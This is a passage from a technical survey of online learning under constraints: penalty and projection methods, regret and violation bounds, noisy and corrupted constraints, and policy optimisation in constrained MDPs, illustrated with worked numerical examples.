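### Why the penalty works

The proof follows the quantity $e^{cQ_t}$. Its slope at $Q_t$ is exactly the weight $w_t$, and since an exponential curve gets steeper, it rises in round $t$ by at most

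$$e^{cQ_t} - e^{cQ_{t-1}} \;\le\; w_t \max\{0, g_t(x_t)\}.$$

The right-hand side is the penalty that the learner pays in that round. The comparator never pays a penalty, because it is always safe. Adding the difference in losses and summing over all rounds therefore gives

$$\bigl(e^{cQ_T} - 1\bigr) + R_T \;\le\; \text{regret of gradient descent on the penalised losses}.$$

Gradient descent has a regret of order $\sqrt T$ times the steepest slope it meets. The weights never decrease, so the last one is the largest, and the regret on the penalised losses is at most $\sqrt T + w_T\sqrt T$. With the chosen $c$, the second term equals $\tfrac12 e^{cQ_T}$, half of what stands on the left. Subtracting it leaves

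$$R_T + \tfrac12 e^{cQ_T} \;\le\; \sqrt T + 1 .$$

The regret is therefore at most $\sqrt T + 1$. For the violation, we need to know how far below zero the regret could be. The learner cannot beat the comparator by more than 1/2 per round, so $R_T \ge -T/2$ and

$$Q_T \;\le\; 2\sqrt T\,\ln\bigl(T + 2\sqrt T + 2\bigr).$$

Over a million rounds, the bound is about 28,000, while the worst possible violation is 500,000. The bound becomes informative after about 700 rounds, far sooner than most of the bounds in earlier sections.

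The exponential is essential because its slope is proportional to its value, so the gradient descent error on the right can never outgrow the term on the left. If the weight instead grows in proportion to $Q_t$, like an ordinary multiplier, the analysis tracks $Q_t^2$, and the same calculation gives a violation of order $T^{3/4}$ if the regret stays at $\sqrt T$.

The logarithm comes from assuming that the learner's total loss could be far below the comparator's. If every loss function curves upwards by at least a fixed amount, Sinha and Vaze obtain a regret of order $\log T$ and a violation of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. For such losses, the violation can exceed order $\log T$ only if the learner's total loss is below the comparator's.

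One experiment used 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. A small neural network estimated the probability of fraud for each transaction before its true label was revealed. The loss penalised false alarms, and the constraint required a probability close to 1 for every actual fraud. The constraint function is never negative, so there is no Slater margin. The violation grew more slowly than the number of transactions. The area under the curve that plots detected frauds against false alarms was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The theorem does not cover this experiment because the losses of a neural network are not convex.

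### When the number of rounds is unknown

The constant $c$ depends on $T$, so the learner must know the number of rounds in advance. The guarantee also limits only the total violation at the end of play. If the learner plans for a million rounds, the bound after 10,000 rounds is still 28,000, although the worst possible violation by then is 5,000. The usual remedy is to restart the algorithm with twice the horizon whenever the old one runs out, but each restart discards what the learner has learned.

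Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, let $c_t$ shrink over time instead, slightly faster than $1/\sqrt t$. On its own, this would allow the exponential to fall from one round to the next, but the proof relies on it never falling. They therefore multiply the running total by $c_{t-1}/c_t$ before adding each new violation, which exactly offsets the change. The learner then has regret and violation of order $\sqrt t$, up to logarithmic factors, after every round $t$ and in any dimension. These factors are large enough that the violation bound, as stated, becomes informative only after several million rounds.

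### What past constraints rule out

A penalty method can be slow to abandon actions that earlier rounds have shown to be unsafe. Suppose the learner chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1, with a loss of $-x$ and the constraint $x \le 0$ in every round. The only safe action is 0, and the first constraint function already rules out every action above 0. If the learner of Sinha and Vaze starts at 1 and plans for 10,000 rounds, the penalty weight starts at 0.005. The learner stays at 1 for about 2,120 rounds, because the gain from a larger $x$ outweighs the penalty until the weight reaches 1.

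The comparator $x^*$ is safe in every round, so the learner can permanently discard any action that has violated the constraint. Let $S_t$ be the set of actions that satisfy all constraints up to round $t$. These sets can only shrink, and each contains $x^*$. The projection method takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then moves to the nearest point of $S_t$. In the example, it moves to 0 after one round and stays there. Its regret is of order $\sqrt T$ in any dimension, by the same distance argument as for the optimistic feasible set. However, the method has to know each constraint function everywhere, not just at the point it played, and it has to find the nearest point in a set defined by all past constraints.

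The projection method's constraint violation depends on geometry. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze proved in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (March 2026) that the violation is at most $4GD\,T^{1/3}$ in two dimensions. Researchers had widely believed that in two or more dimensions, no learner with $\sqrt T$ regret could keep its worst-case violation below $\sqrt T$.

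The argument measures how much of the set each violation removes. Suppose a new constraint leaves the learner's point at a distance $p$ from the new set, so the violation is at most $Gp$. Let $w$ be the width of the old set along the line of the cut, which is perpendicular to the shortest path from the point to the new set.

- If the cut is narrow, with $w \le p$, the perimeter shrinks by at least $p/2$. The perimeter is finite, so all such violations together are bounded by a constant.
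- If the cut is wide, the perimeter shrinks by at least $p^2/(2w)$ and the area by at least $pw/2$. The product of these two reductions is at least $p^3/4$.

Since the total perimeter and the total area are both finite, $T$ wide cuts of equal size can each remove only about $1/T$ of either. Then $p^3$ is at most of order $1/T^2$, so each cut has a depth of at most order $T^{-2/3}$ and the total violation is at most of order $T^{1/3}$. The adversary cannot cause more violation by making cuts of unequal size. In the units used above, the bound for a million rounds is 200, compared with 28,000 for the penalty method.

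### How low can the violation go?

Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the projection method's violation is bounded by a constant, at least in two dimensions, but they disproved this in July. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) shows that an adversary can force a violation of order $T^{(d-1)/(2d)}$ on the method. This is $T^{1/4}$ in two dimensions and $T^{1/3}$ in three, and it approaches $\sqrt T$ as the dimension grows.

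In two dimensions, the adversary starts from a disc and draws $\sqrt T$ circles inside it, each slightly smaller than the one before. It uses the losses to lead the learner to a point on the outermost circle, then imposes a constraint that cuts off this point and just touches the next circle. It repeats this at about $T^{1/4}$ points on the circle before moving to the next one. With a million rounds and ignoring constants, there are 1,000 circles with 32 points each, which makes 32,000 cuts. Each cut causes a violation of about 0.001, so the total is about 32. The learner has about 31 rounds to travel from one point to the next, which is just enough with the method's step sizes.

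This lower bound applies only to the projection method, and another learner might avoid being led from point to point. For learners in general, Sinha and Vaze proved that regret and violation must both be of order $\sqrt T$ on some problems, but their construction needs at least as many dimensions as rounds. In a fixed dimension $d$, the corresponding lower bound on violation is only of order $\sqrt d$. So no known theorem rules out a learner with $\sqrt T$ regret and constant violation for a problem with two dimensions and a million rounds.

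In more than two dimensions, the best violation bound alongside $\sqrt T$ regret is of order $\sqrt T$, without a logarithmic factor. Sarkar and Sinha proved this bound for the projection method in a 2026 paper on the method's geometry. Aggarwal describes the result as holding for a fixed dimension, whereas Balasundaram and colleagues describe it as independent of the dimension $d$.

A learner can also accept more regret to reduce its violation. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) gives an algorithm with regret of order $T^\beta$ and violation of order $T^{1-\beta}$, for any $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1. With $\beta = 2/3$ and a million rounds, $T^\beta$ is 10,000 and $T^{1-\beta}$ is 100. Both bounds grow with the dimension $d$, and the general algorithm covers the action set with a fine grid, which takes on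 the order of $T^d$ operations per round. An efficient version exists if the slopes of the functions change only gradually.

| Method | Dimension | Regret | Positive violation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential penalty, Sinha and Vaze | any | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T\log T$ | known $T$ |
| Shrinking $c_t$, Sarkar and Sinha | any | $\sqrt t$ at every $t$ | $\sqrt t$ and logarithms | nothing further |
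| Grid of actions, Sinha and Vaze | any, bounds grow with $d$ | $T^\beta$ | $T^{1-\beta}$ | $T^d$ operations per round |
| Projection, Balasundaram and colleagues | 2 | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{1/3}$ | whole constraint functions |

### One method for stochastic and adversarial constraints

None of these methods is fully satisfactory when the constraint is stochastic, because the proper comparator is then safe only in expectation. For example, the car's best mixture exceeds the limit on every icy trip. The penalty of Sinha and Vaze would count those violations without subtracting the slack on dry trips, and the projection method would rule out the mixture after the first icy trip.

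In their June 2026 paper on doing without Slater's condition, Yu and colleagues change the penalty method in two ways. Their running total $Q_t$ includes negative constraint values, and the learner sets each round's weight before seeing that round's constraint. Given the past rounds, the comparator's expected penalty is then the weight times the comparator's mean constraint value, which is at most zero.

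This creates a new difficulty. The running total can now fall, and the last weight is no longer the largest, so the exponential term at the end may be too small to absorb the error of gradient descent. Yu and colleagues therefore subtract a small amount $R_t$ from the running total in every round:

$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + g_t(x_t) - R_t .$$

The method sets $R_t$ so that its product with the current weight is at least as large as the error that gradient descent adds in that round. In earlier methods, a positive Slater margin kept the recorded total violation from growing too large. Here, subtracting $R_t$ in each round keeps it under control even if the margin is zero. The true violation exceeds the recorded total by the sum of all the $R_t$, which is only of order $\sqrt T\log T$.

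With a stochastic constraint, the expected regret against the best action that is safe in expectation is of order $\sqrt T$, and the signed violation is of order $\sqrt T\log T$. These bounds hold for adversarial losses in any dimension, and the learner need not know $T$. With an adversarial constraint, a slightly modified version has the same rates for regret against the best action that is safe in every round and for positive violation. The operator must choose which version to run, so the framework covers both cases but is not a best-of-both-worlds algorithm. The framework also assumes that the learner observes the constraint function without noise after each round.

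### Multi-step problems

*An Optimistic Algorithm for Online CMDPs with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the exponential penalty to CMDPs. "Anytime" means that the comparator must be safe in every episode, not that the algorithm can run without knowing $T$. Since expected reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, the learner can treat occupancy measures as points in a convex set and penalise constraint violations as before.

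The learner handles unknown transitions with confidence intervals, as in the stochastic case. It also replaces plain gradient descent with an "optimistic" version, which takes a provisional step using the latest slope as a forecast of the next one, and then corrects that step. The error then depends on how much the slopes change between episodes.

Regret and positive violation are both of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, up to logarithms. Neither bound requires a Slater margin or a known safe policy. If the reward is fixed and a perfect simulator supplies the transitions, the regret is bounded by a constant. The guarantee assumes stochastic rewards, which the learner sees only for the states and actions it visits, but if the constraint is adversarial, the learner needs full feedback on the costs.

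The experiment by Zhu and colleagues provides little evidence about adversaries. They simulated a problem with five states, three actions and five steps for 3,000 episodes and found that the violation grew sublinearly. But the costs they call adversarial were drawn at random from a fixed list of seven values, so the constraint was stochastic in the terms used here.

### Noisy constraint values

All these guarantees for positive violation assume that the learner can tell afterwards whether an action was safe. Aggarwal considers the case where the learner sees the constraint value only with a random error, as with an imprecise meter. The result depends on how the violation is added up.

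Consider a learner that picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and earns $x$. It may face either of two worlds:

- In world A, the constraint is always $x - \tfrac12 \le 0$. The meter adds an error of $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, each with probability one half.
- In world B, the meter is exact, but the constraint itself shifts at random. It is $x \le 0$ in half of the rounds and $x - 1 \le 0$ in the others.

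In both worlds, the reading is $x$ or $x - 1$ with equal probability. The learner can never tell which world it is in, so it behaves the same way in both.

In world A, the action $\tfrac12$ is safe in every round, so a learner that plays $x$ has a regret of $\tfrac12 - x$ per round. In world B, the same learner violates the constraint by $x$ in half of the rounds, or $x/2$ per round on average. Raising $x$ lowers the regret in A but raises the violation in B, and both equal $1/6$ at $x = 1/3$. Over 10,000 rounds, every learner therefore has an expected regret of at least $10{,}000/6 \approx 1{,}667$ in world A or an expected positive violation of at least that much in world B. Smaller meter errors reduce this bound in proportion, but it still grows linearly in $T$.

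This is compatible with the results for stochastic constraints, where noise was no obstacle, even though the constraint in world B also follows a fixed distribution. Those results measure positive violation on the *mean* constraint, which is $x - \tfrac12$ in both worlds. By that measure, the action $\tfrac12$ is safe and optimal in both, so the learner does not need to tell them apart. Aggarwal instead adds up the violations that actually occur. In world B, the action $\tfrac12$ then has a positive violation of 0.25 per round, just as the best mixture for the car still involves some fast trips on ice.

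The example relies on the learner not knowing the distribution of the meter's errors. If it knew that the error was always ±1/2, it could rule out world B. But even if the errors follow a known normal distribution, regret and positive violation cannot both be of order $T^{1-\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta > 0$. To be safe in every round, the learner must know the largest shift the constraint can make, and normally distributed errors blur it so much that locating it takes an enormous number of observations. Aggarwal's lower bound in this case is of order $T(\log\log T/\log T)^2$, which does not rule out a violation that is only slightly sublinear.

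Budget violation, the largest overspend over any run of consecutive rounds, is much easier to control because errors in opposite directions cancel. The penalty method of Sinha and Vaze would fail with noisy readings because it adds up only their positive parts. If the true constraint value is 0 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive part of a reading averages about 0.2, so after 10,000 safe rounds the learner would have recorded a violation of about 2,000.

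Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, keeps a running balance of the signed readings and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative. The weight on the constraint grows exponentially with this balance and is zero when the balance is zero. It also cuts off extreme readings, so a single faulty measurement cannot dominate the balance, and subtracts a small amount in each round, as Yu and colleagues do. Its expected regret is of order $\sqrt T$, and its expected budget violation is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. If the diameter, the slopes and the standard deviation of the noise are all at most 1, the bound on the violation becomes informative after about 13,000 rounds.

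The extra logarithm matches Aggarwal's lower bound for learners that know no action with slack. To see where that bound comes from, let the reward again be $x$, and let the constraint be either $\rho(x-1) \le 0$, so that the best action is 1, or $\rho x \le 0$, so that only 0 is safe. The readings differ by a constant $\rho$, which the learner has to detect through the noise. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, Aggarwal shows that a learner whose budget violation never exceeds $B$ in expectation must have a regret of at least

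$$\frac T4\, e^{-4B^2/T}$$

on some problem. If $B$ is $\tfrac12\sqrt T$, this is about 9% of $T$, however large $T$ becomes. To bring the regret down to order $\sqrt T$, $B$ has to grow like $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

### Comparators between the two extremes

For budgets and other constraints where savings can offset overspending, requiring the comparator to be safe in every round is stricter than necessary. Liakopoulos and colleagues compromise by requiring it to be safe only in total over every window of $K$ consecutive rounds. This works because a multiplier that changes slowly is nearly constant within a window.

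Suppose the multiplier changes by at most $1/V$ per round. If it were constant over a window of $K$ rounds, the comparator term for that window would be at most zero. Because it can change by up to $K/V$, the term can be larger, but by at most order $K^2/V$. There are $T/K$ windows, so the total comparator term is at most of order $KT/V$. A slower multiplier reduces this term but also reacts later to violations. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the trade-off as a regret of order $KT/V + \sqrt T$ and a violation of order $\sqrt{VT}$. With the best $V$, both are of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 for $K=1$, 46,000 for $K=100$ and 215,000 for $K=10{,}000$. When $K$ reaches $T$, the comparator is only safe on average, and the bound becomes linear in $T$, as it must by the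 theorem of Mannor and colleagues.

Sinha and Vaze show that if the learner only needs to satisfy the constraints and has no losses to minimise, it can reduce its budget violation to order $\sqrt{KT}$, or 10,000 for $K = 100$, without knowing $K$. They also show that if no action is safe over any window and the best fixed action has a budget violation of $P$, the learner's violation is of order $P^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt T$.

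Braverman and colleagues replace fixed windows with a more flexible condition for bandits with knapsacks and a single budget. They allow any comparator that spends at most $1/T$ of the budget in each round, as well as any whose spending pattern is close to a pattern that meets this limit. They measure closeness by the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of spending one would have to shift in time, multiplied by the number of rounds it has to move.

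With 10,000 rounds and a budget of 5,000, even spending is half a unit per round. A comparator that spends one unit in every odd round and nothing in even rounds is close to even spending, at a distance of 2,500, because half a unit has to move by one round in each of 5,000 pairs. A comparator that spends everything in the first half is far away, at a distance of 12.5 million, because 2,500 units have to move by 5,000 rounds on average.

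Shifting a unit of spending by one round changes the multiplier applied to it by at most the multiplier's step size. The comparator term is therefore at most the step size times the distance $E$. With a suitable step size, the regret from uneven spending is of order $\sqrt E$, where $\sqrt E$ is 50 for the alternating comparator and about 3,500 for the one that spends everything early. Sublinear regret is possible if $E$ grows more slowly than $T^2$.

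This condition even allows comparators that change over time. Divide the rounds into separate windows of length $w$ and let the comparator choose a new mixture in each, provided it spends no more than that window's share of the budget. Up to logarithms, the regret is then of order

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt w} + \sqrt{wT}.$$

The first term arises because the learner has to find a new mixture in every window, which adds about $\sqrt w$ to its regret each time. The second arises because the comparator may spend unevenly within a window. For a million rounds and windows of 1,000, each term is about 32,000. With much shorter windows, the learner has too little time to learn, and with much longer ones it again faces the dilemma of whether to spend now or save. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The bound uses an example in which the reward per unit spent follows a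 random walk, so the learner can't use past rewards to predict whether spending will yield more later.

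## What if the constraint changes only a little?

If the constraint stays close to one fixed constraint in most rounds, the learner can again aim for the full reward of the best action that is safe on average. Regret and positive violation grow with the corruption $C$, which is the total distance between the constraint's means and that fixed constraint. With full feedback, both are of order $\sqrt T + C$. With bandit feedback, the known regret bound is much weaker if the learner doesn't know $C$ and an adversary chooses the rewards.

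### Measuring the change

Let $\bar g_t(a)$ be the mean constraint value of action $a$ in round $t$. The corruption is

$$C = \min_{g}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_a \bigl|\bar g_t(a) - g(a)\bigr| ,$$

where $g$ ranges over all fixed constraints. For each action, the best choice of $g(a)$ is the median of its means over the run.

Suppose the car makes 10,000 trips with ice on a random half of them, except that a cold snap makes ice certain on 100 trips. On those 100 trips, the constraint's mean rises from 0.5 to 1 for driving fast and from −0.3 to −0.1 for driving slowly. Each of these trips adds $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$ to $C$, so $C = 70$ regardless of when the cold snap occurs. Even if both means jumped from −1 to +1, 100 altered trips would make $C$ only 400.

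Random variation does not add to $C$, so $C = 0$ if the probability of ice is the same on every trip. But if dry and icy trips strictly alternate, the means alternate too and $C$ is 7,000, even though the pattern is easy to predict.

The cold snap hardly affects the comparator. Its share of fast trips falls from 0.375 to 0.371, and its reward falls from 0.50 to about 0.497 per trip. The adversarial theorems would guarantee the car a reward of only 0.27 per trip.

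### Widening the confidence intervals

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that every observation comes from the same distribution. If the cold snap covers the first 100 trips, the averages after those trips are 1 for fast and −0.1 for slow. With full feedback and the simplified width $1/\sqrt t$, the optimistic feasible set then allows the car to drive fast at most 18% of the time. The comparator lies outside the set from the 11th trip to the 817th, so the usual regret proof, which requires it to be inside, fails. Hoeffding's full width is about 5.5 times as large, so only a longer cold snap, such as one of 1,000 trips, would exclude the comparator.

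A learner that knows $C$ can prevent this. The altered rounds shift an average of $n$ observations by at most $C/n$. The comparator has to be safe under the average constraint of the whole run, which differs from the fixed constraint by at most $C/T$. The learner therefore widens its interval to

$$\xi + \frac Cn + \frac CT ,$$

and the comparator stays in the set in every round, with high probability. For $C = 70$, the two new terms add up to about 755 over 10,000 trips, compared with 200 for the simplified ordinary width. Regret and positive violation are of order $\sqrt T + C$, up to logarithms. This also holds under bandit feedback, where $n$ is the number of times the learner has taken the action.

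No learner can always keep both regret and violation below order $C$. Suppose the learner plays the finite version of Mannor and colleagues' two-by-two game for $n$ rounds, followed by rounds in which both actions have a reward and a constraint value of 0. Compared with a constraint that is always 0, each round of the game adds at most 2 to the corruption, so $C \le 2n$. The game forces a regret or a violation of order $n$, which is therefore at least of order $C$.

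The learner also needs a good estimate of $C$. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues show that if the estimate is too low, their violation bound still holds, but the learner may exclude the best policy. If the estimate $\hat C$ is too high, the learner allows too many policies, and the violation bound rises to order $\sqrt T + \hat C$.

### Full feedback when C is unknown

In February 2026, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues presented ConOMD-FS, an algorithm that needs no guess. It keeps the ordinary intervals, even though the comparator may be outside the set for a while. After each round, it does the following:

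1. It updates the average constraint values and builds the optimistic feasible set with the ordinary width.
2. It takes a step of mirror descent, which picks the mixture in the set that best balances a low loss in the last round against closeness to the previous mixture. Closeness depends on the ratios of the probabilities.
3. It mixes in a $1/T$ share of uniformly random play, the "fixed share" step that also appears in primal-dual methods.

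The analysis needs a mixture $x^\circ$ whose mean constraint value is at most $-\rho$ in every round. For the car, driving slowly gives $\rho = 0.1$, because of the cold snap. This mixture always passes the safety test with at least $\rho$ to spare, while the comparator $x^*$ fails it after round $t$ by at most $C/t + C/T \le 2C/t$. A mixture of the two therefore passes if it gives $x^*$ the weight

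$$\alpha_t = \frac{\rho}{\rho + 2C/t} .$$

This is the fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ from the adversarial case, with the largest possible violation of 1 replaced by $2C/t$. As $t$ grows, the weight approaches 1. For $\rho = 0.1$ and $C = 70$, the weight is 0.07 after 100 rounds, 0.42 after 1,000 and 0.88 after 10,000.

In round $t$, the mixture loses at most $1-\alpha_t \le 2C/(\rho t)$ compared with $x^*$, and these losses add up to order $C/\rho$, up to a logarithmic factor. But the learner has to track this mixture, which changes over time. The proof divides the run into phases that double in length, about 20 for a million rounds, and uses the first mixture in each phase as the target for the whole phase. This works because a mixture that passes the test keeps passing it later with high probability. The fixed share step lets the learner adjust quickly when the target changes.

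The violation also stays of order $\sqrt T + C$, since the altered rounds make the estimates too optimistic by at most $C/t$. The same rates hold when rewards are adversarial and the learner sees only the reward of the action it took, as long as it still sees every action's constraint value. For example, a car might receive a report on the road surface after each trip but measure only its own travel time.

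For $T = 10^6$ and $C = 1{,}000$, $\sqrt T + C$ is 2,000, but the actual bounds are far larger. With two actions, one constraint, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, they are about 86,000 for the violation and about 720,000 for the regret. The regret bound is useless in the car example, because the comparator's total reward is only about 500,000.

### Bandit feedback and forced exploration

Under bandit feedback, altered rounds can distort an estimate for much longer. Suppose the car has driven fast only 60 times in half a million trips, and 50 of those trips were in the cold snap. Its average for driving fast is about 0.92 instead of 0.5, and will stay there until the car drives fast again. With full feedback, those 50 trips would have shifted the average by only 0.00005.

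If rewards followed a fixed distribution, the learner could gradually concentrate on the best mixture and so collect the data it needs. An adversary can prevent this by making fast trips unrewarding for a long time and rewarding afterwards. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues therefore start their bandit algorithm, ExpOpt-ConOMD, with a forced exploration phase:

1. The learner takes every action $T^\beta$ times, whether or not it seems safe. It chooses $\beta$ between 0 and 1 beforehand.
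2. For the rest of the run, it uses mirror descent on the optimistic feasible sets, without the fixed share step.

After the first phase, the altered rounds can distort any average by at most $C/T^\beta$. A mixture that gives $x^*$ the constant weight $\rho/(\rho + 2C/T^\beta)$ then stays in every later set, so the target no longer moves. It loses at most $2C/(\rho T^\beta)$ per round, or $2CT^{1-\beta}/\rho$ in total. Exploration itself costs order $T^\beta$ in regret and in violation. If $\beta$ is at least 1/2, the bounds are of order

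$$T^\beta + C\,T^{1-\beta} \ \text{ for regret} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T^\beta + C \ \text{ for positive violation.}$$

For smaller $\beta$, the ordinary learning error of order $\sqrt T$ replaces $T^\beta$ in both bounds. The algorithm also needs a single action with slack in every round, whereas a mixture of actions is enough under full feedback.

Here are the bounds for a million rounds and $C = 1{,}000$, without constants, logarithms and the factor $1/\rho$:

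| $\beta$ | Exploration rounds per action | Regret | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.6 | 4,000 | 255,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.75 | 32,000 | 63,000 | 33,000 |
| 0.9 | 251,000 | 255,000 | 252,000 |

With $\beta = 1/2$, the regret bound exceeds the number of rounds, so it is uninformative. With $\beta = 3/4$, the bound is informative, but the car has to drive fast on 32,000 trips regardless of the risk, and those trips alone cause a positive violation of about 16,000.

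For $C = 1{,}000$, $\beta = 3/4$ gives the lowest regret bound, but the learner has to choose $\beta$ without knowing $C$. If the constraint never changes, $\beta = 3/4$ gives a regret bound of 32,000 instead of 1,000. A small margin also raises the bound. With $\rho = 0.1$, the factor $2/\rho$ in the second term increases the bound for $\beta = 3/4$ and $C = 1{,}000$ from 63,000 to about 664,000.

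### Many guesses under one master

The earlier method of Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues achieves order $\sqrt T + C$ for both regret and positive violation in CMDPs, with bandit feedback and without knowing $C$. However, $C$ also depends on changes in the rewards, since it is the larger of the reward corruption and the constraint corruption.

Their first algorithm, NS-SOPS, assumes that $C$ is known. It widens the intervals for both rewards and costs as above, and before each episode it solves a linear program to find the most promising policy. For unknown $C$, a master algorithm called Lag-FTRL runs about $\log_2 T$ copies of NS-SOPS, each assuming a different corruption: 2, 4, 8 and so on. For a million episodes there are 20 copies, and if the true corruption is 1,000, the tenth copy is close because it assumes 1,024. In each episode, the master picks a copy at random, plays its policy and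 passes the feedback to that copy only. It then adjusts the probability of picking each copy according to how well the chosen copies did.

Reward alone would be a bad criterion, because copies that assume too much corruption may collect more reward by playing unsafe policies. The master therefore subtracts a penalty for each unit of estimated positive violation. In an episode of $L$ steps with rewards of at most 1 per step, each unit of violation lets a policy collect at most $L/\rho$ more reward than the best safe policy, so a penalty of $L/\rho$ is high enough, as with the cap on multipliers in primal-dual methods. The master uses a slightly higher penalty, and setting it requires knowing $\rho$ or a lower bound on it.

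A copy may also perform badly just because the master rarely picks it, which leaves it with little data. To compensate, the master gives a copy a bonus whenever its probability of being picked falls to a new low.

If rewards follow a fixed distribution, this method's bounds for $T = 10^6$ and $C = 1{,}000$ are of order 2,000, much better than those of forced exploration. But if the reward for driving fast drops by 0.4 halfway through the run, the reward corruption is 200,000 and both bounds rise to about 201,000, even when the constraint never changes. Such a drop does not affect the 2026 algorithms, because their $C$ covers only the constraint.

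The bounds also grow with the size of the CMDP. Even when $C$ is known, they multiply it by $|X||A|\ln T$, which is about 14,000 for 100 states, 10 actions and a million episodes. The master algorithm adds a factor of $L\ln T$, or about 280 for 20 steps. *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs*, the 2025 conference version of this work by Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, gives the same rates in $T$ and $C$.

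### Earlier work on bounded drift

Earlier papers on changing CMDPs limited the drift, which is the sum of the changes between consecutive episodes. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) allows rewards, costs and transitions to drift, and compares the learner with the best safe policy of each episode. Its algorithm restarts its estimates at regular intervals to discard old data. If every episode has a known amount of slack, regret and signed violation are both of order $T^{2/3}B^{1/3}$. The drift budget $B$, which the algorithm needs as an input, also includes changes in the best policy.

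One environment can have more drift than another but less corruption. The table shows this for the car over a million trips, leaving out constants and the slack. In the first row, ice is certain on 100 isolated trips scattered through the run. In the second, ice becomes certain halfway through and stays that way.

| | Corruption $C$ | $\sqrt T + C$ | Drift $B$ | $T^{2/3}B^{1/3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
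| 100 scattered icy trips | 70 | 1,070 | 221 | 60,000 |
| Permanent ice from halfway | 350,000 | 351,000 | 1.1 | 10,000 |

The scattered trips produce 200 changes, one at the start and one at the end of each trip, while the permanent change happens only once. Because the bounds use different comparators, we can use the numbers to see how change affects each guarantee, but not to judge which algorithm would earn more.

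*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) removes the need to know $B$ by using a second learning algorithm to choose how often to restart. The regret is of order $T^{8/9}B^{1/3}$, compared with $T^{4/5}B^{1/3}$ when $B$ is known. The paper guarantees zero signed violation, but only in very long runs. Its theorem for known $B$ requires more than $10^{37}$ episodes even with one state, two actions and one step.

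*Bandits in Flux* (2026) continues this line for problems without states. It uses bandit feedback and a comparator that may change in every round.

### Is the weaker bandit bound necessary?

With $\beta = 1/2$, the corruption adds $C\sqrt T$ to the regret under bandit feedback but only $C$ under full feedback. It is not known whether this gap is necessary. The gap arises only if the learner has bandit feedback on the constraint, does not know $C$ and faces adversarial rewards. If any of these conditions is missing, existing algorithms achieve regret of order $\sqrt T + C$. When the rewards also change, but only a little, $C$ must include their changes for this bound to hold.

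Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues conjecture that some gap is unavoidable. They expect that two problems exist, with $C$ of order $\sqrt T$, such that any learner with positive violation of order $\sqrt T$ on one has regret of order at least $T^{1/2+c}$ on the other, for some constant $c > 0$.

They reason that an adversary can concentrate its changes on the rounds in which the learner is likely to observe the constraint. Suppose the learner takes an action with probability 0.5 in 2,000 out of a million rounds and never in the others. In each round, the adversary raises the action's constraint value by the probability with which the learner takes it. The corruption totals 1,000, or an average of 0.001 per round, but all of the roughly 1,000 values the learner sees are too high by 0.5. If the learner had instead taken the action with probability 0.001 in every round, the corruption would also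 total 1,000, but the values the learner sees would be too high by only 0.001. Adversarial rewards can induce the first pattern by making the action attractive for only a short time. This is difficult to prove because the two problems would be partly random and partly adversarial, and the standard arguments for lower bounds cover only one or the other.

Two papers from September 2026 leave the conjecture open. Aggarwal proves lower bounds for noisy constraint values, but allows the constraints to change freely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*, study corrupted records of rewards and spending, such as an expensive advertisement repeatedly recorded as cheap. If the learner knows a bound $\Gamma$ on the corruption, forced exploration gives a regret of order $T^{2/3} + \Gamma T^{1/3}$, the same form as above with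 $\beta = 2/3$. Without forced exploration, the regret is of order $\sqrt T + \Gamma$, provided the learner's choices yield informative enough data on every action. But the true rewards in their model follow a fixed distribution, and their bounds for unknown corruption are larger because the learner must compare several guesses.

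## What does policy optimisation achieve when decisions unfold over many steps?

Most of the CMDP algorithms described so far search for a good occupancy measure, which requires solving a linear or convex program before every episode. Policy optimisation avoids this program by adjusting the action probabilities in each state separately. For stochastic rewards and constraints, it achieves the same $\sqrt T$ rates for regret and positive violation as the algorithms that solve linear programs, if the learner knows the Slater margin. It also achieves these rates for adversarial constraints if the comparator has to be safe in every episode and the learner has full feedback.

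### Updating one state at a time

The entries of an occupancy measure depend on one another because the flow into each state must equal the flow out of it. So an algorithm that works with occupancy measures has to solve for all the entries together. WC-OPS, a method by Stradi and colleagues that uses weighted cost estimates, does this in every episode, as do S-OPS and MA-OPS.

Policy optimisation uses the long-run value $Q(x,a)$ instead. This is the expected reward minus penalties from state $x$ to the end of the episode if the learner takes action $a$ now and follows its current policy afterwards. In the two-step trip from the first section, suppose the multiplier is 2, and the car starts fast half of the time, goes slowly in a crowd and fast on a clear road. The second step is then worth 0.2 in a crowd and $1 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$ on a clear road. A fast start leads to a crowd with probability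 0.8 and a slow start with probability 0.4, so

$$Q(\text{start},\text{fast}) = (1 - 2\times 0.5) + 0.8\times 0.2 + 0.2\times 0.5 = 0.26,$$
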